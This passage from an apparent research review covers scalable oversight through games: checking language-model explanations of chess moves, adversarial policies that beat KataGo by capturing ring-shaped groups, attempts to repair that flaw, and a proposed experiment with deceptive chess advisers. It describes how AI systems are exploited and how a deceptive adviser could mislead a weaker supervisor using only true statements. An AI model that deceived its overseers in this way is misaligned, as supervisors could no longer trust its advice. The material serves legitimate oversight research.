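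Learning from an engine probably makes people better judges of the kinds of position they have studied with it, especially if they can question it and see how it would refute their own ideas. A Go professional today is less likely to reject a good opening move just because it looks strange. There is much less reason to expect better judgement in complicated middle-game fights, where the Korean professionals' own decisions didn't improve, or about mistakes the engine makes consistently, since people would learn those from it too.

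A direct test would be fairly cheap. Players would accept or reject an engine's recommended moves, some of which the researchers know are wrong, before and after training with that engine. The wrong moves could come from Haque and colleagues' comparison of Leela with endgame tablebases, which provide exact answers to score against. The researchers would count missed errors and false alarms separately. They would also include a group that trained for the same time with a different engine. If that group caught more of the first engine's mistakes, supervisors would do better to learn from a system other than the one they oversee.

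## Can an engine's choice be explained in words, and how is the explanation checked?

A supervisor who can't judge an engine's move may still be able to judge a reason for it. An explanation can be good in at least three ways: it can accurately describe what the engine computed, give a true reason why the move is good, or help a person choose better moves, and an explanation that does one of these may fail at the others.

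*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two comments on a single move. White has a king on h1, a bishop on g2 and a queen on e7. Black has a queen on f4 and a rook on g5, and moves the queen to h4 with check. White's king has to go to g1, because blocking with the bishop allows checkmate. Black's rook then takes the bishop on g2, which gives check again and opens the line between the two queens. White has to deal with the check, and Black's queen then captures White's.

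The first comment gives this line, which is the true reason, and a player who read it would win the queen. The second says the check builds a decisive attack and mentions a threat to move the queen to h2. Hebbar and colleagues consider its claims defensible and its verdict correct, but it never mentions the rook's capture. A reader who followed it could also lose the game, because nothing protects a black queen on h2 and White's king on g1 can take it.

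Neither comment reports how an engine found the move. One engine might search far enough to find the capture of the queen, while a network without search might favour the check because similar checks often win. The first comment would be equally true in both cases. A player would learn almost nothing from an accurate report of how the engine chose, such as the share of search visits the move received. A player who followed the bad rule "always give check" would still choose the right move here.

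### Reporting what the engine computed

Such reports were easier to produce before Stockfish had a neural network, when it scored positions by combining named factors such as mobility and danger to the king. In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) ranked the factors behind a recommended move by weight and described the highest-weighted ones in sentences. These sentences explained only how Stockfish scored a position, not the search that led it there.

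In a multi-day experiment on endgames, one version of these sentences significantly improved people's play compared with both control conditions. That version also included expert knowledge missing from Stockfish's formula, such as whether a move leads to checkmate. Players needed this added knowledge, even though it made the text a less faithful report of the engine.

A neural network has no named factors that could be listed to explain its choice. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to a Leela network, so that Leela's activations feed into the model as it writes. Their system, QUEEN, writes a short analysis, then gives its move and the expected continuation. Over 32 games, its estimated rating was 2697 on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster has 2730.

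QUEEN's explanations were weaker than its play. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that judged them, gave them 4.45 out of 5 for fluency but only 2.76 for using chess concepts correctly. It gave its own explanations 3.61 for concepts, although it plays about 600 points worse than QUEEN. It may have favored its own work, but two other weaker players also scored higher than QUEEN.

QUEEN's text is not a report of Leela's choice either. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN picked a different move from Leela in 538. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as evidence that QUEEN doesn't just copy Leela's move and then write a justification for it. That is reasonable, but the text still may not explain QUEEN's own choice. Since the analysis comes before the move, researchers could test this by changing a sentence partway through and seeing whether the move changes. Finding out what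 Leela computed would still require tracing its activations, as Lin and colleagues did for the missed checkmate.

Putting an engine's output into words also loses information. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) compares a language model that receives a chess agent's internal state directly with one that receives the agent's output as text. The model that received text did worse, especially on tasks that require tracking several steps. The paper calls this gap "verbalization debt".

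### Testing whether a reason generalizes

Press and Golubev test whether a stated reason separates good positions from bad ones, without looking at what happens inside the engine. They write each reason as a yes-or-no program called a motif. For example, a motif might return "true" whenever the player to move has two bishops and the opponent has at most one.

To test motifs, they do the following:

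1. Take a position from a master-level game where Stockfish 18 gives one move an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns and scores an alternative at least 75 lower.
2. Let Stockfish continue from each move in several ways, stopping at quiet positions. Keep 12 positions where the advantage survives (positives) and 12 that follow the weaker move (negatives).
3. Return to the good continuations and replace a late move with one that throws the advantage away. Keep eight of the resulting positions (nearby negatives), which share most of their moves with positives.
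4. Show a language model four positives and four negatives, and ask for motifs that tell them apart.
5. Run the motifs on the 24 positions the model hasn't seen, eight of each kind.

The generalization score is

min(share of positives marked true, share of negatives marked false, share of nearby negatives marked false).

In one test position, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the pawn capture and false after the queen capture, so it fits the examples perfectly. But the pawn's position is a by-product of one line of play and has little to do with who stands better. The pawn is still on d6 in a nearby negative, where the advantage has gone. If the same were true of all eight nearby negatives, the three shares would be 1, 1 and 0, and the motif would score 0, whereas an average would give it 0.67.

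Press and Golubev call such motifs brittle, and language models mostly produced brittle ones when asked directly. In one position, a motif from Anthropic's Fable 5 only checked that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5.

### How BinProp finds better motifs

Their alternative, BinProp (for "binary properties"), builds a stock of general motifs before it explains any particular move. It uses 200,000 positions from strong players' games, half winning for the player to move and half losing. The language model proposes a motif, and the program computes

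Δ = share of winning positions where it is true − share of losing positions where it is true.

"Ahead in material" is true in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 points. BinProp rejects motifs with a Δ of one point or less. If more than 70 percent of the winning positions that satisfy a new motif also satisfy an existing one, BinProp keeps only the motif with the higher Δ. The model receives the result, often with positions where the motif failed, and tries again, for 100 rounds in all.

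To explain a move, BinProp checks which motifs in the stock fit the positive and negative examples. It ranks them by Δ multiplied by fit and returns the top few.

Press and Golubev tested eight language models on four games. These are the average scores for four of the models, in percent, with direct prompting first and BinProp second:

| Model | Chess | Go | Draughts | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
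| Fable 5 | 3.1 → 29.6 | 15.9 → 31.4 | 35.5 → 24.1 | 26.9 → 32.7 |
| Opus 5 | 4.9 → 29.1 | 19.0 → 30.1 | 42.5 → 48.3 | 30.0 → 32.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 → 20.5 | 24.5 → 30.0 | 39.3 → 50.2 | 27.5 → 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3 → 21.4 | 5.1 → 14.9 | 13.0 → 35.2 | 8.6 → 29.3 |

All eight models improved in chess, Go and shogi, though most of the shogi gains were small. In draughts, seven improved and Fable 5 got worse. DeepSeek's gain in chess could be chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from −0.4 to 8.8 points.

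These gains mostly show the value of testing reasons on a lot of data, because direct prompting had no access to the 200,000 positions. Checking motifs against the example positions mattered far more than the back-and-forth with the model. Without that check, one model's score fell from 17.8 to 1.6 percent. The gains don't show that the back-and-forth helps, and in shorter runs three of the four best chess models did better when they proposed each motif without seeing earlier results.

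The scores are also low in absolute terms. A program that guessed at random would average about 35 percent, because the lowest of three shares tends to fall below half. No model reached 35 percent in chess. Motifs can score below random guessing because they often give the same answer for a positive and its nearby negative, which makes one of the three shares very low. The score is therefore useful for comparing explanations, but a motif that scores 30 percent does not reliably show which player stands better.

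### Do strong players and Stockfish agree with the score?

Fifteen titled players, mostly FIDE Masters (two ranks below grandmaster), compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same model, and the player chose the one that better explained why one position was better. These are their preferences, with 95 percent intervals:

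| Explanation preferred | All questions (232 choices) | Questions with at least 75% agreement (133 choices) | Unanimous questions (71 choices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinProp's | 59.9% (48.5–70.9) | 66.9% (49.6–82.8) | 74.6% (48.4–94.7) |
| The higher-scoring one | 60.8% (49.8–71.5) | 68.4% (51.4–84.0) | 77.5% (52.9–95.2) |

All three intervals for BinProp include 50 percent, so the study doesn't establish that strong players prefer it. The evidence for the score itself is slightly better, but only on questions selected because the players agreed. Two players who saw the same question chose the same explanation 63 percent of the time, so their preferences are a noisy standard.

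Press and Golubev also checked whether better motifs help pick better moves. They drew many sets of ten motifs, fitted a simple formula that predicts Stockfish's evaluation from each set, and tested how often the formula gave the better evaluation to the continuation that began with Stockfish's best move. Sets with higher generalization scores agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66. The check is useful but not independent, because they also used Stockfish to label positions as positives and negatives.

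The score applies to the program, not the sentence a person reads. A language model writes that sentence afterwards, and a script checks only the facts it can verify, such as where the pieces are.

### Checking commentary claim by claim

ACT-Eval, a method from Hebbar and colleagues, uses a language model to split a chess comment into separate claims and each claim into parts. It then checks the parts with more than 15 tools, which can list legal moves, find the pieces attacking a square, play out a variation or get an evaluation from Stockfish. One example is the claim that moving a queen to e4 centralizes it, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. The move does centralize the queen, but the queen doesn't attack b4 from there and a pawn on e5 blocks the file, so the claim fails.

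Tools can check claims about where pieces stand, what they attack, which moves are legal and who is ahead in material. They can also test a concrete threat or compare two moves, but those results are only as reliable as the engine. They can't determine whether a bishop is on its "most active" square or whether a side has the initiative, so ACT-Eval leaves purely strategic claims out of its accuracy figures. They also can't determine whether a true fact is the one that matters, so the researchers compare comments on 125 moves with points that experts made about the same moves.

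They tested six language models on 325 moves. Four of them wrote comments both with and without the tools:

| Model | Wrong parts, without tools | Wrong parts, with tools | Expert points covered, without tools | Expert points covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
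| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

The worst model, the small Qwen3-8B, got 55.5 percent of parts wrong without tools. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but even at low rates, errors accumulate over a paragraph. If errors were independent, then at GPT-5.4's error rates a comment with ten checkable parts would be entirely correct 8 percent of the time without tools and 38 percent with them.

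The comments' judgments of the moves are more worrying. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticized 5 of the 41 mistakes and blunders and 34 of the 224 good moves. It was no more likely to criticize a bad move than a good one, so a reader could not have used its approval to tell them apart. With tools, it criticized all 41 bad moves and only two good ones, because it could look up Stockfish's evaluations.

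A language model that grades comments without such tools is an unreliable check. In a sample of 500 comments, ACT-Eval found 264 in which at least half of the checkable parts were wrong. An earlier method, which gives a language model Stockfish's analysis and a human comment for reference, gave 40 percent of those 264 a relevance score of at least 4 out of 5.

ACT-Eval makes mistakes too. Experienced players agreed with 83 to 94 percent of its "wrong" verdicts but only 14 to 57 percent of its "correct" verdicts. Part of that gap comes from a strict rule that counted "mostly correct" as incorrect. Of 29 claims that four players all confidently marked wrong, ACT-Eval missed 21 percent, while the same model without tools missed 48 percent.

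Some errors occur when the model misreads correct evidence. One comment claimed that White couldn't stop a knight from reaching b4. The tools showed that the knight could still go there after several White replies, which supports the claim, but the model treated this as a refutation. The checking rules also count a threat as real if the move is legal, even if it wins nothing. That helps explain how the comment that recommended giving away the queen on h2 could pass.

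### Does the explanation help anyone play better?

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, measured how useful an explanation is by having people play with it in front of them. Stockfish worked out the best moves and several strong replies, and OpenAI's o3 model turned these into a written plan. Thirty university students solved puzzles with no help, with a human author's solution or with o3's plan. Stockfish then estimated the probability of winning from the final position. In a harder version, the opponent could choose among three replies, and the researchers followed the one the student handled worst.

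| | Opponent plays the best reply | Opponent has three replies |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Human-written solution | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| o3's plan | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped the students. They did better with o3's plan when the opponent played the expected move, and better with the human solution when the opponent could deviate, though these differences are small compared with the variation between students. Still, a test that follows only the main line could favour a plan that omits an important reply. When o3 solved the puzzles itself, it did better with its own plans in both versions, so a language model is not a safe substitute for a human reader.

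Telling o3 which concepts were relevant to a puzzle, such as "fork", did not improve its score. On a separate set of 100 puzzles, it scored 0.622 without help, 0.611 with a list of relevant concepts, and 0.813 with a plan based on Stockfish's analysis. Knowing the relevant concept may also not have been enough for the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts.

A plan can also be useful without containing a general reason. Press and Golubev had Fable 5 write plans in the style of Cui and colleagues, then turned the plans' claims into motifs. The motifs scored 2.4 percent, slightly below direct prompting. A plan tells the player how to answer each reply, and it can do this without identifying a property that separates good positions from bad ones.

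Asking people whether an explanation helped is a much weaker test. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave online workers chess puzzles with recommended moves. Some workers saw no explanation, some saw an empty one such as "This move is the most advantageous", and others saw an informative one, such as that a pawn forks (attacks at once) the king and a rook. The paper concludes that most explanations make users more satisfied, regardless of quality or correctness. The experiment supports the claim about quality, but it didn't test correctness because the empty explanations were uninformative rather than false.

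### When should a supervisor trust a fluent explanation?

An explanation should make a supervisor more confident in a move only if she would have been less likely to see that explanation for a bad move. Fluency doesn't justify more confidence, because a language model can write equally well about a blunder. Even a true explanation may not justify it, since almost every bad move has some real advantage to point to. An adviser built to mislead could therefore use only true statements, a danger that experiments with deceptive chess advisers address more directly.

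A supervisor can test the checks herself by asking the same system to argue for a move she already knows is worse. If that argument passes just as well, the checks don't distinguish the better move from the worse one. She can also ask for an explanation that could be shown to be wrong, such as a concrete continuation or a property that should disappear when the advantage does. She can check "the rook takes on g2 and wins the queen" by playing it out on a board, which is mostly impossible with a claim like "Black has a decisive attack."

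The rules of chess are enough to check where a piece stands or whether a move is legal, however strong the supervised system becomes. Checking whether a threat works, or which positions count as nearby negatives, usually requires an engine that evaluates positions correctly. In the fortress that Stockfish scored as seven pawns in its own favour, the drawn positions would wrongly count as positives. A motif that explained the supposed advantage by Stockfish's extra material could then get a high score for describing Stockfish's mistake.

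## What blind spots do superhuman Go programs have, and can they be repaired?

Most tests of a Go program use opponents that try to play good Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published in 2022 and revised in 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues instead trained an opponent only to beat one program, KataGo. This opponent loses to novices, but it won nearly every game against KataGo running at settings that made it far stronger than the best human players.

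In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group with two separate enclosed holes is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both, and a stone placed in either hole would have no liberties. A group is dead if it can't avoid capture, even while it is still on the board. Two passes in a row end the game. The winner is the player with more stones and surrounded territory, after White receives a few points for moving second.

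### Training an opponent against one program

An adversarial policy is a player that learns to beat one particular program by exploiting its errors, not to play well in general. Wang and colleagues trained one against a fixed version of KataGo. Like any Go player, it can only place stones or pass. During training, the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but they did not use its internal parameters.

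The training resembles self-play, except that the adversary plays against KataGo and learns only from its own moves. The search also has to change because ordinary MCTS assumes that the opponent chooses moves in the same way as the searching player, which makes a trap that a good player would avoid look worthless. On KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead runs KataGo's network and samples a move from its policy output.

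Suppose a trap wins the game for the adversary unless KataGo plays one particular reply, in which case the adversary loses. An ordinary search that finds this reply will value the trap at close to −1. If KataGo's policy output gives the reply a probability of only 0.1, the adversary's search values the trap at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

This method ignores KataGo's own search, so it underestimates KataGo's strength. A more accurate version runs a full KataGo search on each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplies the compute required by KataGo's number of visits. The simpler method was good enough in most of the experiments.

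An adversary that starts with random weights would lose every game to a strong opponent, which would make it hard to train. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained theirs against old, weak versions of KataGo published by its developer, David Wu, and moved to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough. For their main attack, they then raised KataGo's search step by step to 131,072 visits per move.

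### Winning by a pass

When KataGo played without search, the first adversary beat it in 99.9 percent of games, after training with 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo. The adversary takes one corner and leaves stray stones in the areas that KataGo surrounds. Human players would agree that those stones are dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games leave them on the board, where they stop the surrounding area from counting as KataGo's territory. KataGo needs to capture them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game with the adversary ahead.

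In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. On average, it predicted after its final move that it would win by 135 points, but it lost by 86.

In reply to suspicions that KataGo was only following human custom, Wang and colleagues say that they had switched off its human-style options and that it lost under rules it had trained on. Even so, this pass-based attack is weak evidence about KataGo at full strength, because it stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move. A hand-written rule that forbids passing until a pass can't affect the result also defeated the attack in all 1,000 games.

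The patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves in a shared area loses stones there, so the right choice is to pass. The patched KataGo isn't allowed to, so it plays the losing move. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched KataGo. This produced the cyclic attack, which wins by capturing a large group that forms a ring. The training took about a million games and 14 percent of the computation that had gone into KataGo. The adversary searched 600 visits per move in all these matches:

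| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The patch was on in the first two matches and off in the last two. It made little difference, since the adversary won 97.3 percent of games without it when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The ten-million-visit match had only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 84 percent. That is still remarkable, because Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits, and ten million take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

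In one game, the adversary played White against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and the capture went like this:

1. White opened so badly that KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90 percent before move 10.
2. From move 20, White built a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. This was the bait. Elsewhere White stayed near the edges and left the centre to Black.
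3. Black surrounded the bait, and the surrounding stones joined up into a ring.
4. From move 74, White slowly surrounded the ring from outside. This took more than a hundred moves, and Black had many chances to break out.
5. Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move that a person who had played for a few months might find. After that, the ring could not escape.

Black's easiest defence in such games is usually to capture the bait before White captures the ring. Suppose the bait and the ring have four liberties each, none shared, and it is Black's turn. If Black starts filling the bait's liberties now, Black captures it on the fourth move, when White has filled only three of the ring's. If Black plays elsewhere just once, White fills one of the ring's liberties first. White then needs three more moves while Black still needs four, so White captures the ring first.

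The decisive mistake can therefore come well before the capture, which makes it hard for a search to detect. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen the wrong move in these positions with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight of the ten when given 500,000.

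The final adversary was harder to beat with more search. In five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. This is probably partly because the gap between mistake and capture was longer. The gap averaged 8.4 moves in the final adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, compared with 6.4 in the earlier adversary's wins against KataGo with fewer visits.

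### A weak player that beats a strong one

A Go novice who co-wrote the paper beat the cyclic adversary as both Black and White. A public version of the adversary played over 2,300 games on the KGS Go server and ranked about 17 kyu, which is novice level. Elo ratings can't represent these results, because the novice would need a higher rating than the adversary, the adversary a higher rating than KataGo, and KataGo a higher rating than the novice.

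Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. Those rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

A person who understood the idea did far better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that other people ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they were set to 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

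### What goes wrong inside the network

In the games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical boards to check that the ring itself causes the misjudgement. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. The change shifts the score by at most one point and doesn't affect the best move or which groups can survive, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently.

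The researchers then compared the network's activations on such pairs. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each holding one number per board point. Two or three of these channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was complete. The difference was weaker when the ring was safe from capture and disappeared in a control pair where the ring was already broken on both boards. Training KataGo on ring positions later changed the same channels.

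This is good evidence of where the network represents rings, but it doesn't show that these channels cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues only observed the activations, and they say the cause may lie elsewhere. Activation patching, which Jenner and colleagues used on Leela, could settle this. Researchers would record the channels' activations when KataGo evaluates the board with the broken ring, insert them when it evaluates the board with the complete ring, and check whether its evaluation improves.

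Wu has suggested that the error comes from how information about a group spreads through the network, from stone to stone. In a line of stones the information eventually reaches an end, but in a ring it can go round again, and the network may be unable to detect that it has already counted those liberties. In the race above, counting the ring's four liberties twice would give eight against four, and playing elsewhere would look safe.

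The idea fits the behaviour, but nobody has confirmed it. It also leaves unexplained why the network makes these mistakes even though KataGo's input includes liberty counts, which Wu added to fix earlier mistakes with very large groups. Perhaps the double counting affects something less direct, such as the network's estimate of how many ways a group has to escape.

### Three attempts at a repair

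Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. They trained fresh adversaries against each repaired program, because a defence that stops only known attacks is of little use against an opponent who can look for new ones. These are the main results for cyclic attacks, including two of the earlier ones:

| Program under attack | Its visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the program's |
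|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (no repair) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 (hand-built positions) | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (hand-built positions) | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 (hand-built positions) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
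| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row gives 10 percent instead of 14 because Tseng and colleagues arrive at a higher estimate of what KataGo's own training cost.

Wu began training KataGo to defend against ring captures in December 2022. He spent hours preparing ring positions by hand, including sets in which the same group has different numbers of liberties, and started 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from them. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary couldn't win one game in 50 against KataGo with 32 visits. But after the adversary received more training, it won 47 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

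Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training, and the adversary won only 3 percent of games against the May 2024 version. A new adversary that captures larger, oblong rings then won 75 percent of games against that version at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. Adapting it from an existing adversary took less than 1 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

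In the table, the December 2023 and May 2024 versions of KataGo faced different adversaries, so the adversaries' win rates don't show that KataGo became easier to beat. The adversary with the oblong rings also beat the December version in 35 percent of games at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that version did. Each win rate is the best anyone has achieved so far, so a low one may mean that the program is robust or that the search for an attack was poor.

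One adversary uses an attack that doesn't involve rings. It leads KataGo to give up two stones for no good reason, in a place where KataGo needs to capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary's dead group comes back to life. This adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above 1,024. A longer search can find this trap because it always works within a few moves, whereas a ring can be lost many more moves before it is captured.

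**Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The next repair was automated. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. To keep its general strength, KataGo played 82 percent of its training games against itself. After nine rounds, it was 107 Elo points weaker than the original at 4,096 visits, though still clearly superhuman.

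With moderate search, the final program beat all the adversaries it had trained against. The next adversary won 59 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits. This adversary's rings differed from the earlier ones mainly in the shape of the bait, and a person who can stop one version can stop the others. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the rings it met in training without learning what they have in common.

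The repair made some attacks harder. Two adversaries that trained without access to the intermediate rounds won 81 and 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but only about 5 percent at 4,096 visits. Training can stall for a long time before it suddenly improves, as it did for the original adversary, so these two might have improved with more training.

The computation required limited the number of rounds. The attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences, so Tseng and colleagues propose looking for more efficient ways to find attacks. The program could then train against many more of them.

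**A different architecture.** All the programs known to have the flaw probably used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. Wu thought that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* also suspected convolution, and suggested that retraining only moves the weakness elsewhere.

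Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a transformer, which can directly relate any part of the board to any other. They estimate it reaches the level of the top human players at about 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

The program also lost to adversaries that used rings of stones. The original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits, and an adapted version won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. On a smaller 11-by-11 board, the researchers built a ring position that Black should win. With 512 visits, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 percent, which was about right.

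The flaw can therefore occur without convolution. The comparison is limited because the transformer had only 16 layers and far less training than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better. The 467 percent in the table includes the compute used to train the original adversary, but adapting that adversary alone still took 73 percent as much compute as training the transformer.

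Of the causes they haven't ruled out, the researchers most suspect self-play. A program that only plays against itself may rarely produce rings, and when it does, its opponent misjudges them in the same way and doesn't exploit the mistake. This would explain why programs with different networks share the flaw and why more training didn't help. As the transformer grew stronger, it became more vulnerable to the original adversary, and so did a convolutional program that the researchers trained for comparison.

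Self-play may cause these blind spots, but this is unconfirmed because the researchers didn't train a program any other way. One possible test is to train a program against a varied population of opponents, including some that look for weaknesses rather than try to play well.

### Does KataGo still have the flaw?

The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and the program has changed since then. *Transformers are here*, an undated notice from the commercial analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has released transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often. KataGo's public training run continues, according to the release notes for version 1.16.5.

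Neither source mentions rings. The earlier transformer's failure is a reason not to assume that the new design removes the flaw. But KataGo's transformers are presumably much stronger, and unlike the earlier one, they may have trained on ring positions. Running the existing adversaries against the new networks would be a useful start, but even if they won no games, that wouldn't show the flaw was gone. The May 2024 version also nearly stopped the earlier adversary, and an adapted one then won most of its games against it. Whether the flaw remains will be unclear until someone trains a new adversary against the current networks.

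### Other attacks and other games

Wang and colleagues discuss two related Go studies. In *Are AlphaZero-like agents robust to adversarial perturbations?* (2022), Lan and colleagues added two moves to a board position, barely changing KataGo's evaluation at 800 visits. KataGo then played badly when it used fewer than 50 visits. This is weaker evidence of a practical flaw, because an opponent in a real game can't choose KataGo's moves.

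Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a copy of AlphaZero, using a method much like Wang and colleagues'. The adversary won 90 percent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 percent when it searched with 800 visits. This copy may not have been superhuman, since estimates of its strength range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best.

Chess and shogi programs may be less vulnerable. Neither game has anything quite like a Go group, whose safety can depend on stones all around the board, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit. Chess engines do misjudge fortresses, but a fortress usually saves the weaker side a draw, while a ring wins the game. Researchers could apply the same training method to the chess engine Leela, and a serious attempt that failed would be valuable evidence that the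 problem is partly specific to Go.

### Hidden errors, or an unfair opponent?

These results could mean that KataGo's strength in ordinary games hides serious errors, or that the errors matter only against an opponent that has trained against it.

Several facts support the second reading. People had used KataGo to play and analyse games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw. Finding the ring attack took a million games against a program that never changed. Rings are also rare in normal play, so they give a professional little reason to distrust KataGo's advice about an opening.

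But an opponent no longer needs to train against the program. Pelrine won with an idea he had learned from game records, and it worked on programs the adversary had never played. The errors can also matter without a hostile opponent. Someone who asked KataGo to analyse a ring position could get a confident wrong answer. Wang and colleagues also set up a position by hand in which Black can always win by following a simple rule for connecting groups. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 percent of the time.

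Both readings can fit the same facts. Suppose, for illustration, that a ring decides one ordinary game in a thousand, and KataGo mishandles nine out of ten rings. Over 1,000 ordinary games, it would lose about one this way, which nobody would notice. An opponent who could force a ring every time would win about 900. KataGo judges rings equally badly in both cases, and the only difference is who chooses the positions. The first reading is therefore right about the program. The second is right that ordinary users will seldom see the problem, but wrong that it is harmless unless someone trains against the program.

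Surprisingly, a human supervisor often knows better than the system in these games. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in a game and reliably get a much better result. All the programs they tested fail this standard, because an amateur could stop the attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the bait.

Their definition lets an all-knowing observer choose when the person takes over. A real supervisor would have to choose for herself, and KataGo's stated confidence would mislead her because it stays above 99 percent until the ring is almost lost. She could instead look for contradictions, such as KataGo giving opposite verdicts on two boards that differ by one unimportant stone. But to make that comparison, she would first have to suspect that the ring mattered.

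## Can a player tell honest advice from deceptive advice when the adviser is stronger?

When KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, it misleads its users only by accident. A deceptive AI would do more damage, because it would choose the bad advice its supervisor was most likely to accept. Chess is convenient for studying this, because a strong player can recommend a losing move that a weaker player won't recognize as bad.

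Miller and colleagues proposed an experiment with four participants: a player, an opponent of about the same strength, and two much stronger advisers. One adviser wants the player to win and the other wants her to lose. One of them, chosen at random, advises her for the whole game. She knows the odds of getting each adviser but not which one she has. Before each move, the adviser sends her a recommended move, several moves, or moves with reasons.

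All four would be programs at first, because self-play training takes millions of games. People could take the player's place later. The opponent would train separately, so it never learned to take the advisers into account. The player would commit to a move before seeing the advice, and could then only keep that move or switch to a recommended one, so that researchers could measure whether the advice had any influence.

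The most important result would be how high the chance that an adviser is honest must be before a well-trained player listens to it at all. Miller and colleagues say that a threshold of 40 percent would be worse news for the oversight of powerful AI than a threshold of 20 percent.

Both the honest adviser and the hostile one would probably have a hard time. If the hostile adviser recommends obvious blunders, the player will stop listening, so it has to know which moves will look good to people but fail a few moves later. It can recommend strong moves to win her trust, but then she may reach a position that she can win without help. The honest adviser can't prove its honesty, because the hostile one can send all the same messages. The best move may also look so bizarre that the player rejects it, so an honest adviser might do better to recommend a slightly weaker move that she can see is sound.

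### When does it pay to listen?

Suppose the player wins half her games alone, 95 percent if she follows an honest adviser in everything, and 10 percent if she follows a hostile one. Blind trust pays if the chance of honesty is greater than

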